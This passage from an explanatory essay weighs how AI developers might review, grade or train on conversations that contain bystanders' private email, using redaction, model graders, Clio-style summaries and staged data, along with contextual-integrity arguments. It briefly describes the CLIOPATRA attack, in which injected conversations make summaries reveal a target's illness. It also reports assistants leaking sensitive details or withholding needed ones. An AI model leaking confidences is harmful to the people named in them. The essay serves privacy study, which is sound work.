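Nobody knows how many matches they missed, so they also created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. They masked the names in a sample of the interviews that models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. All these people had public web pages, and most private correspondents have less information about them online. The 3.4% figure may be a better guide to ordinary records, though it also comes from professionals describing their work.

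Redaction may protect bystanders less well than users. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 675 legal and online documents. When the software concentrated on protecting one person, it left the other people in the document substantially more exposed. In a record of Ben's week, the obvious person to protect is Ben, so the other people in it could be more exposed. The paper also reports that masking over 90% of identifying details could still leave most of a person's information open to inference.

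Removing more detail makes the record less useful. If the software gives every person the same label, a reviewer can't tell Ana from Marta, and if it removes the date, nobody can check whether the assistant got the 14th right. Consistent labels such as PERSON 1 and PERSON 2 solve the first problem but, like the codes in the Illinois study, leave the story unchanged. Microsoft's Azure tool reduced the risk most in the tests by Krčo and colleagues, but it also often deleted harmless words.

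The software could also change the story, for instance by turning the choir solo into a wedding speech. In Wen and Li's tests, substituting plausible false details halved the models' average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. The software would have to make the same changes in the assistant's summary, or the reviewer would find mistakes that the assistant had not made.

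### Models that grade and summarize

Developers can also give a second model the email, the assistant's summary and grading instructions, and collect only the grade. No reviewer sees Ana's words, and the model can grade far more conversations than people could read. Developers can use the grades to compare versions of the assistant or to train it.

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, tested whether language models' grades match people's opinions. They had GPT-5 respond to 90 scenarios involving private information, then asked 94 people in the United States and five models to rate how helpful the responses were and how well they respected privacy. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), people scored 0.36 with one another and the models scored 0.78. But the models' ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's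 average ratings (0.24 to 0.68). A company could therefore easily mistake agreement among its automated graders for accuracy.

One of the graders' errors resembles the confusion about Marta. It concerns a scenario in which Emily asks John for job-hunting tips and the response instead tells her about Alex's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants who rated the response noticed that it did not do what Emily had asked. All five models rated it helpful in all five of their separate attempts.

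Most of these graders were fairly small models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. But people would still disagree with each other. Participants split three to two on whether a message to a childcare service should include the children's names, and a single grade can't show such a split.

Anthropic uses a related system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), to study patterns across many conversations. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a further check removes any group whose description contains private information. Ben's question might fall into a group called "Summarize recent emails",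 and the analyst would see the group's description and size but not his conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these safeguards on 5,000 conversations, using a model to detect private information. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, in 1.5% of the individual summaries and in none of the group descriptions. They defined private information as anything that could identify a person, a small group or an organization, so the safeguards are meant to protect Ana as well as Ben. Original conversations probably contain private information much more often when people connect their mailboxes.

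Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each use it to study about 250,000 conversations, without access to the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify people from the results and identified no users. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz used invented medical chats and a local copy of Clio to show that an attacker who adds conversations can make the summaries reveal a target's illness. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical in the real system.

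The results can also mislead analysts. If they ask Claude what the assistant did wrong, it will find a fault in every conversation unless it can answer that there was none. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

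People still read some real conversations to check or supplement these systems. Reviewers checked the accuracy of Clio's summaries by comparing 200 of them with the original conversations. Half of the conversations came from a random sample of ordinary use, and the reviewers judged 93% of the summaries in that half accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left a topic out. A question about a week's email is likely to produce a conversation of this kind. When Anthropic uses Clio to detect abuse, it drops some of the privacy safeguards, and authorized staff can read flagged conversations.

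An automated grader still exposes Ana's email to another model, and the provider may store the grader's notes, which are new data about her. If the provider then trains the assistant on the conversation because it scored well, her words enter the training data without any human having read them.

Under contextual integrity, a program that can't gossip or recognize Ana is a less troubling recipient of her email than a stranger. Malkin and colleagues found a similar view among the smart-speaker owners they surveyed, but some owners objected even to a program. An automated grader also reads Ana's email for the provider's purposes, not just Ben's.

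### Staged data

In an invented mailbox, Ana, Marta and the choir are all fictional. An engineer or a language model writes a few hundred messages, including the email about the lymphoma and the older one about the hospital tests, then asks the assistant what Ben has missed. The engineer knows who is ill, so the answer is easy to check.

A company can also pay a group of friends to write to one another from new accounts for a month. Everyone in the group agrees to the review, so none of the correspondents are bystanders. The participants would still have to invent the relatives and colleagues they mention, or get the real ones' consent. Their messages would probably be more varied than those a model writes, but people who know that a company will read their email may leave out the subjects an assistant most needs to practice on.

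Written scenarios test a single decision without a complete mailbox. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to tell the choir's director that Ana can't sing the solo. The message has to say this to be useful, and it should name the concert, but mentioning Ana's lymphoma would reveal too much.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments on 1,350 scenarios of this type. The researchers used language models to invent the people, their requests, and the emails, calendar entries and other records that the assistant consulted. Some scenarios concerned the person making the request, and others a third party or several people. The researchers kept only scenarios in which an assistant had revealed something sensitive. For each one, at least two of 599 annotators compared two possible responses, marked what each response wrongly revealed or left out, and explained their preference.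 This produced 3,516 annotations.

The best model in the tests, GPT-5.5, revealed sensitive information in 23.3% of test scenarios, or 14.5% when its instructions stressed privacy. With those privacy instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 revealed it less often (22.8%, down from 34.1%) but left out necessary information more often (16.5%, up from 10.8%). The researchers selected difficult scenarios, so these rates don't show how often assistants reveal sensitive information in ordinary use. The companies that make the two models have also released newer ones since.

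Tamber and colleagues also trained small models on staged data. The table shows the results for one of them, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, with ordinary instructions. A response counts as good if it reveals nothing sensitive and omits nothing necessary.

| Source of the training signal | Reveals too much | Leaves out too much | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
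| Lists of words to include or withhold | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| A grader trained on the annotations | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| A grader that sees the annotations for the same scenario | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The assistant kept secrets best with the trained grader, but partly by withholding more of what the recipient needed. When the grader could read people's explanations for the scenario, the assistant revealed about half as much as before and omitted slightly less. Even then, two thirds of its responses revealed too much, omitted something needed, or both. The explanations also made graders more consistent. When pairs of larger models saw them, their agreement on what counted as revealing too much rose from 0.47 to 0.71.

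The word lists in the table come from an earlier Microsoft method that trains a model to reason about contextual integrity. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that researchers first told models to work out which details a task needed before answering. This reduced the share of Mistral-7B responses that revealed sensitive information from 47.9% to 28.8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3 because it also withheld details that the task required. The researchers then rewarded models for completing the task with only appropriate information. Mistral-7B's rate was then 31.1%, and its helpfulness score was 1.84, slightly above the original score. The training did not reduce Llama-3.1-8B's rate, which was 18.2% before and 18.5% afterwards.

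Microsoft also developed PrivacyChecker, a set of instructions that needs no training. Before sending anything, the assistant lists the five parameters of each flow and decides whether to allow it. PrivacyChecker reduced the share of cases in which GPT-4o revealed sensitive information from 33.1% to 8.3%. The benefit was smaller when o3 used three working tools such as email, with the rate falling from 28.6% to 16.7%.

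A developer can teach an assistant much about discretion without using anyone's real mail. But staged data reflect the biases of the people or models that write them. The three models that wrote the PrivacyAlign scenarios produced so many about health that the researchers had to limit the number. Otherwise, an assistant trained on the scenarios might have practiced mostly on emails like Ana's and rarely on other private matters, such as inheritance disputes.

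The annotators also saw only a short story and the two responses, not all the records the assistant had consulted. They could judge whether a message to the choir should mention lymphoma, but might not have noticed that it named the wrong sister. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that invented scenarios may be unrealistic, but argue that collecting and sharing real ones would itself violate people's privacy.

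### Which substitute would have revealed the mistake about Marta

The table shows each method applied to Ben's summary, assuming that he has not reported the mistake and that the provider has kept both of Ana's emails with the record of his question.

| Method | Would it reveal the mistake? | Would it reveal the cause? | Who reads Ana's real email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction with one label for all names | Probably not | No | A reviewer |
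| Redaction with consistent labels | Yes, if the conversation is in the sample | Yes, from the older email | A reviewer |
| An automated grader | Probably, if it compares the summary closely with the emails | Possibly | A model |
| Grouped summaries, as in Clio | Only if similar mistakes are common and an analyst asks about them | No | A model |
| An invented mailbox | Only if it happens to contain a similar pair of emails | Yes | Nobody |

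Redaction with consistent labels shows most clearly what went wrong. The reviewer can see that PERSON 1 wrote about her own illness, and that the summary attributed it to PERSON 2 because of an older email about PERSON 2's hospital tests. But the reviewer has also read everything Ana wrote except the names and the date.

An automated grader could find the same contradiction without showing the email to a person. But it might make the same mistake as the assistant, especially if both are versions of one model and both rely on the older email. The developer could reduce this risk by using a different model and asking it a narrow question, such as who is ill according to the most recent email.

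Clio would probably place the conversation in a large group about summarizing email, where nothing would distinguish it from conversations with accurate summaries. An analyst could check every conversation for news attributed to the wrong person, but someone would first have to suspect that the assistant makes this mistake.

Once a developer suspects that an assistant is confusing one relative with another, an invented mailbox is the best tool. An engineer can write 500 variations in which one relative is ill now and another was ill last year, then change the relationship, the dates and the order of the emails until the pattern is clear. The same set can later show whether a correction worked. A grader's label of "wrong family member" is therefore enough for the engineer to begin, and nobody has to open Ana's email unless the invented versions fail to reproduce the mistake.

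### What real use still supplies

Developers can invent realistic tests only if they know how people use an assistant, and their assumptions may be wrong. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly gave AI low-stakes tasks, but the Stanford team that used Anthropic's system found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, such as legal or financial questions. Public collections of chats are a poor substitute for an assistant's own conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on one called WildChat, but it contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Grouped summaries can show developers how people use an assistant without a person reading anyone's email.

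Covering many languages with staged data is harder. Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio sorted conversations by topic with over 92% accuracy in all 15 languages they tested, including Georgian and Armenian. But a model had written those conversations, and real friends use dialect, abbreviations and private jokes that it may not know. Paid speakers can supply some of these. Redacting real messages may also work less well in languages other than English. After redaction with Presidio, a widely used tool, Krčo and colleagues could re-identify 48% of people in English text, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. Redaction by GPT-4.1 worked about equally well in all three, so a company can avoid much of that difference by paying for a better tool.

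Rare failures are the strongest reason to want real feedback, but random human review is not a good way to find them. If the assistant confuses two relatives in one summary out of 100,000, reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations have only about a one in ten chance of seeing it. An automated grader that checks a million summaries will encounter about ten cases. But if it also wrongly flags 1% of the correct summaries, those ten will be mixed in with roughly 10,000 false alarms, and a person or another system will have to separate them.

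A user's complaint is much more precise. Ben knows both sisters, so he will recognize the mistake as soon as he reads Ana's email himself. If he reports that the assistant confused the person who was ill with her sister, an engineer can use that report to start building the invented mailbox. If the engineer can't reproduce the fault, the remaining evidence is in Ana's two emails.

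## Whether improving an assistant can justify using bystanders' data

Suppose the engineer has tested the assistant on 500 invented mailboxes and it has handled every one correctly. It still told Ben that Marta has lymphoma, and the only evidence of why it did so is in Ana's two emails. Ben reported the mistake and is happy for the engineer to open the emails, but nobody has asked Ana.

The manufacturer faces a similar choice with the dinner recording, which Ben's smart speaker made by mistake while Ana was talking about her diagnosis. The recording would help the manufacturer train the speaker to ignore the sound that activated it, but it also contains the name of Ana's illness.

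### The case for using them

A message belongs partly to the person who receives it. Ben may keep Ana's email, reread it and act on it. Her illness also affects his life, since he has to tell the choir and will probably worry about her. If he needed Ana's permission for every sentence about her, he could hardly describe his own week.

But having a share in something does not entitle a person to use it in every way. In 1741 the poet Alexander Pope sued a bookseller who had printed his letters, and the Lord Chancellor held that the recipient of a letter might own the paper but did not gain the right to publish the words. Ben's share in the email plausibly covers what he does with it as Ana's friend, but much less clearly covers giving the text to a company for its own use.

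Defenders of review can reply that people have always consulted others about letters they receive. Ben might show Ana's email to his wife, or ask a friend who is a nurse what Hodgkin lymphoma is. He doesn't need permission for this, and Ana would probably be glad that he took the trouble. In these cases, though, Ben picks the adviser, the adviser helps him respond to Ana, and both understand that they shouldn't spread the news.

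An engineer who investigates Ben's complaint is fairly similar to such an adviser, or to a technician who sees a message while repairing Ben's phone. The comparison does not fit a reviewer who receives the email in a random sample, because Ben has not asked for help and will not get any. The custom of consulting others is therefore a much stronger argument for using the email to fix a particular fault than for using it in routine review or training.

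The harm from one excerpt also seems small. A contractor abroad reads three lines without a name, rates the summary and moves on. If only a model processes the text, there may be even less to object to. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "weak access", in which somebody or something acquires personal information, from "strong access", in which another subject perceives or understands it. Some philosophers think that only observation by a person affects the intrinsic value of privacy, and that a machine's copy matters only through its consequences. On that view, the reviewer wrongs Ana more directly than the training run does, unless the model later repeats her words to somebody.

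One reply is that Ana can be wronged without being harmed. Reading a friend's diary is wrong even if the reader puts it back exactly where it was. The low average harm is also misleading. Most excerpts will do no damage, but a few will reach someone who recognizes the choir, or concern someone hiding from a violent partner. Those people are no better off because the other excerpts were harmless.

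The remaining argument for using bystanders' data is that better assistants benefit many people, including bystanders. Ana has an interest in Ben hearing the right news about the right sister. She may also use an assistant that improved because developers studied other people's mail, so it might seem unfair for her to accept that benefit and refuse to contribute. This is the best argument for a general practice of review, because it treats Ana as a participant in the exchange.

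The argument works less well for correspondents who use no assistant, because they share the risk but benefit only indirectly. Even Ana never asked for the benefit, so receiving it is a weak reason for her to owe her private correspondence in return. The size of the benefit matters less than how much of it depends on her email. An assistant can already learn to put personal news above invoices from invented mailboxes and paid volunteers, but Ana's email may be the only data that explains this particular confusion about Marta.

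### A confidence that Ben cannot waive

Under contextual integrity, the objection to review begins with the change in who receives the information and why. A commercial purpose alone doesn't make review wrong, since phone companies also carry private messages for money, but their customers pay them to deliver those messages. When a developer trains on Ana's email, it uses the content for a product, and nobody involved in that decision has a duty to consider her interests.

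The word "assistant" makes this easy to miss because it suggests that everything the software does is for Ben. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, eds., 2026) records a similar worry about the word "agent". Participants at this meeting of contextual integrity researchers thought the word could hide who is acting, whose interests the software serves and where the data go.

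Ben's permission can't fix this if Ana wrote in confidence. In her 2007 statement of the theory, Nissenbaum defines confidentiality as a principle that prohibits people who receive information from sharing it with others. If Ben could lift that prohibition whenever he liked, it wouldn't restrict him. American law treats some professional relationships this way. *Privacy Law's Role in an Information Economy* lists the protections for what people tell lawyers, psychotherapists and spouses as examples of law attaching responsibilities to social roles. A lawyer can't waive a client's privilege in order to test software with the client's secrets.

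Confidentiality is looser between friends than in legal practice. Ana surely expects Ben to tell his wife, and she has asked him to tell the choir something. Ben has to judge what else she would accept, and he may sincerely believe that she would not mind an engineer reading her email to correct a mistake about her. He may well be right, but he is much less able to judge whether she would mind routine sampling or training, because he doesn't know who would read the email or what would happen to it.

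This objection does not apply to most of Ben's mail, such as Ana's suggestion of lunch on Friday, because it contains no confidences. But a company can't reliably tell which messages contain confidences without processing them all, and it most needs to correct mistakes about serious personal news.

### How small harms add up

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) classifies the ways one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. These dependencies arise from social ties, from similarities between people or from differences between them. Natalie Ram's 2022 review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains two kinds of tie that match the cases here. In a "passthrough", as with Ana's email, one person passes on information about another, or two people share it through an intermediary such as Gmail. A "bycatch", such as Ana's voice on Ben's speaker, is information about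 one person that a device collects incidentally but foreseeably while recording another, as with police body cameras.

Ben can prevent disclosures from his mailbox by not connecting it, but he did not choose when his speaker activated by mistake. The manufacturer knew that such mistakes would happen, so it is more responsible for the recording than Ben is.

Barocas and Levy argue that people can scarcely make decisions that protect their own privacy, so recognizing shared privacy interests should not add the burden of protecting their friends' privacy. This counts against the warnings and permission clauses that companies use to make users responsible for everyone whose data is in their mailboxes.

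In *Privacy as a Public Good*, Fairfield and Engel (2015) explain in economic terms why individual choice fails here. People who are careless with data harm "nonconsenting outsiders". In standard theory, people who consider only their own benefit produce too little privacy for society as a whole, even if they all value privacy equally.

Suppose each person in a large circle of friends exchanges email with 40 others. Allowing review of that email gives a user a benefit worth 5, perhaps through a discount, and does each of the 40 correspondents a barely noticeable harm of 0.2. Each user gains 5 and bears none of the harm from their own choice, so everyone allows review. Each person then gains 5 as a user but loses 8 as a correspondent of 40 other users. They would all be better off if nobody allowed review, but anyone who stops alone gives up the 5 and still loses 8.

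The result depends on the size of the harm. If the harm to each correspondent were 0.1, everyone would lose 4 and gain 5, and general review would be worthwhile. Nobody has measured the actual harm. A better assistant is also partly a public good, because one user's feedback helps millions of others and barely affects that user's own answers. So the economic argument can explain why Ben's decision is a poor guide to what is best for everyone, but it doesn't show that developers receive too much data overall.

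Fairfield and Engel are more hopeful than the standard theory, because groups in experiments cooperate more than it predicts, especially when members can talk to each other or penalize those who take advantage. A choir, for example, could agree to keep assistants out of its group chat. The 40 people who write to Ben can't do this, since most of them don't know one another or realize they have anything in common. In *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, Regan (2016) asks for a clearer account of what a group is and more attention to the platforms on which groups meet. Both gaps matter for a mailbox, where the provider may be the only party able to identify everyone affected.

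Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, adds that companies also have something to lose. He compares users' trust to a fishery that can recover from some exploitation but collapses under too much. The problem may be worse for correspondents than for users, because Ana doesn't know which assistant her friends use. If one provider's conduct makes her stop writing about her health, the careful providers lose her candour too.

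Another difficulty is that the company can still build software that draws conclusions about Ana even if it leaves her email out of the training data. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that the more representative a company's consenting sample is, the less anyone else's refusal matters. A model that learns from a few thousand volunteers how people hint at illness can recognize Ana's hints as well.

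The same observation weakens the company's case for using her email. If volunteers are representative enough to reveal the general pattern, the developer doesn't need data from people who never agreed to share it. But it may still miss rare failures that no volunteer encounters, such as the one in Ben's summary.

### Objections to judging by context

Much of the case against review relies on contextual integrity, a theory often criticised for favouring existing practice. Nissenbaum partly accepts this criticism, which is why she treats the old norm only as a presumption. Her discussion of voting shows how purpose, rather than age, can justify a rule. Citizens vote in secret because this protects their equal voice, while members of parliament vote openly because they are accountable to the people they represent.

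Her reply largely answers the objection in Ana's case. A developer can overcome the presumption by showing that reading Ana's email serves the purposes of friendship better than any alternative. It could probably show this if the email were read by an engineer trying to stop assistants from telling people that the wrong friend is ill.

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Mihailis Diamantis raises a more serious worry about what would happen if judges had to apply the theory in disputes between companies and individuals. The judge would first have to identify the setting. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, but Google would probably describe its users as consumers, and advertisers and website owners might have other descriptions. Diamantis thinks all of these could be accurate in a sense and still irreconcilable.

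A provider could do the same with Ana's email by calling the context "software maintenance", in which companies ordinarily inspect the data that caused a fault. Nissenbaum insists that a context is a social domain, not a technology or a business model, which is a good answer to that. It helps less when several social domains overlap. Ana's news belongs to friendship and health, and partly to the choir. In this case, all three have norms against strangers reading it. But if she had written that she was infectious and still coming to rehearsal, Ben's loyalty to her would conflict with what he owes the other singers.

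Diamantis also objects that the later stage of the test includes too many values and does not rank them. A judge may have to weigh autonomy, efficiency, security, democracy and the pursuit of wealth, and could defend almost any result. Under a theory based on consent, a company that never disclosed what it was doing has clearly committed a violation. That clarity is an advantage, but the theory has a serious drawback when applied to bystanders, because under it Ben's spam filter would also be a violation.

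One way to reduce the uncertainty is to set a minimum that no benefit can override. *The 7th PrivaCI report*, edited by Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider (2025), summarizes a proposal by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin to judge information flows by whether people keep certain basic capabilities, such as bodily health and relationships with others. A flow that pushed someone below the minimum for one capability would be unjust, even if it improved another. This would rule out using a message that could reveal where a survivor of domestic violence lives, however much it improved the assistant, but would not settle whether to use an ordinary email about lunch.

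Many new practices have no norm yet. Inferences, which Nissenbaum places higher up her "data food chain", are part of this problem. She retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person to confess to him was a murderer. Another guest then greets the priest and says that he was the first to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks knows who the murderer is, though neither remark identifies him alone. An assistant can make the same kind of inference by combining Ana's remark about the solo with an entry in Ben's calendar, and the norms for each fact may not cover what they reveal together.

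Nissenbaum uses the term "data primitives" for the data at the bottom of the chain, such as mouse clicks or bare GPS coordinates. They appear to have no meaning in themselves, and she concedes that the theory's norms therefore don't cover them at all. The sound that woke Ben's speaker may be a data primitive. An engineer can't learn anything about Ana's health from a third of a second of speech that resembles the wake phrase, and it is hard to name a norm of hospitality that covers such a fragment. But software might still recognize her voice from several of them. Nissenbaum offers no general solution and writes that it is too early for one, so the developer has to decide how to treat such data.

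The most troubling objection is that companies can change the norms. Diamantis argues that a consumer's victory in court lasts only until companies bring back the practice in a modified form, while a company's victory is more permanent because the practice continues until people regard it as normal, and the theory then offers few ways to reverse it. The computer scientist Noah Apthorpe calls a related danger "context gaming". According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's account of his talk, an organization can use misleading design to shape what people expect, so that a questionable flow of information seems appropriate.

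People may also go along with a practice without approving of it. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with 19 high school students, who were mostly comfortable with how school software handled their academic data. But schools often require the software, so the students may have accepted it only because they had to. Ana is in a similar position if nearly all of her friends use assistants, since she could refuse only by no longer writing to those friends.

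Nissenbaum answers that an evaluator can examine an established norm as critically as a new practice. She hopes this will expose "the tyranny of convention" where it exists. So in principle, habituation changes only the presumption, and reviewing Ana's email would still have to serve the purposes of friendship. But someone has to do the evaluation, and the company that benefits from the habit has no reason to do it.

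Apthorpe suggests combining contextual integrity with data minimization, the GDPR's rule that personal data must be limited to what is necessary for a purpose. Companies can abuse this rule too, by defining the purpose broadly, but data does not become necessary because people are used to having it reviewed. A developer would still have to explain why 500 invented mailboxes were not enough.

### What could stand in for Ana's consent

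Developers sometimes describe consent as impossible to collect when nobody has tried. In the case of the confused sisters, Ben could text Ana that his assistant had mixed her up with Marta and ask whether an engineer may read her emails to find out why. Ana would understand what she was agreeing to. The provider could build the question into its form for reporting mistakes. Asking would not work for a random sample of 100,000 conversations. It might work for the dinner recording if Ben remembers who was at the table, but he usually won't know that the speaker recorded anything.

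Notice is the easiest substitute. Ben's email program could add a line to his messages saying that an assistant reads his mail and that people may review some of it. Like a label on a Messages thread, the line would come too late for what Ana has already written. It would also face what Barocas and Nissenbaum call the transparency paradox, in which a notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter. A card next to the speaker has similar limits, and a guest who reads it would find it awkward to ask the host to unplug the speaker. Notice lets people protect themselves, often by saying less, but it does not strengthen the company's justification for using what they do say.

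A refusal list would do more for email. Ana could register her address once, and providers would remove messages from that address before any review or training. This is technically easy because every email includes the sender's address, and providers could compare scrambled addresses instead of sharing a readable list. But the list would not protect Marta, who appears only by name, or remove what Ben writes about Ana in his own words. Barocas and Levy's work on differences also suggests that if only a few people refuse, the refusal itself can look suspicious. For recordings, a refusal list would require a sample of Ana's voice, just as a search for her recordings would.

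Bystanders such as correspondents and guests could also be represented by a board that can approve or reject each review programme, as Barocas and Nissenbaum's comparison with medical research suggests. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* supports a broader move from individual rights over data to more democratic institutions for governing data.

The board would be well suited to setting rules for false activations, because the recordings are similar enough for one set of rules to cover them all. It could not examine each email, and its members would know nothing about Ana's choir. It could still decide that engineers may open reported conversations but not use them for training.

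Two findings from the symposium reports suggest caution. Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss examined 52 research proposals submitted to an ethics review at Stanford and found that only 19 explicitly discussed privacy. A board that relies on a developer's description of the risks may therefore miss many of them. Representing bystanders is also difficult. EU law provides for neutral intermediaries between individuals and organizations that want their data, but Michiel Fierens and colleagues see no clear equivalent for groups, whose members may become a group only once somebody processes their data together. Ana would never have voted for her representative, so the board would need to earn her trust in some other way, such as by having the power to stop a programme and publish its reasons.

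Some legal scholars would instead impose a duty of loyalty on companies. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes a duty owed to the people who trust companies with their data. Ana trusted Ben, but she may never have dealt with the company. Unless lawmakers extended the duty to her, it might even work against her, since a company loyal to Ben would want to give him the most accurate summary it could.

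Limiting what the company may use the data for would protect Ana more directly. The engineer could open the two emails only to find the cause of the reported mistake, write an invented pair that reproduces it, and then delete the originals. None of Ana's sentences would enter a training set, and the engineer would be acting much like the technician who repairs Ben's phone. For the dinner recording, software could keep only the fraction of a second that woke the device and delete the rest before anyone listened. The stricter of the European regulators' two positions on accidental recordings would forbid even that. Ethically, using the fragment seems acceptable if the company doesn't try to identify whose voice it is, since guests gain the most from a device that wakes less often.

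Outsiders can't see whether a company keeps to such limits, and companies revise their promises. Letting the board inspect a log of every email an engineer opens would help with the first problem. The second requires a rule that new purposes apply only to data collected after the change.

These measures work better together than alone, and none of them replaces asking Ana when Ben can easily do so. If she refuses, the engineer must not open her emails. The fault will probably appear again in somebody else's mailbox, and that person's friend may agree.
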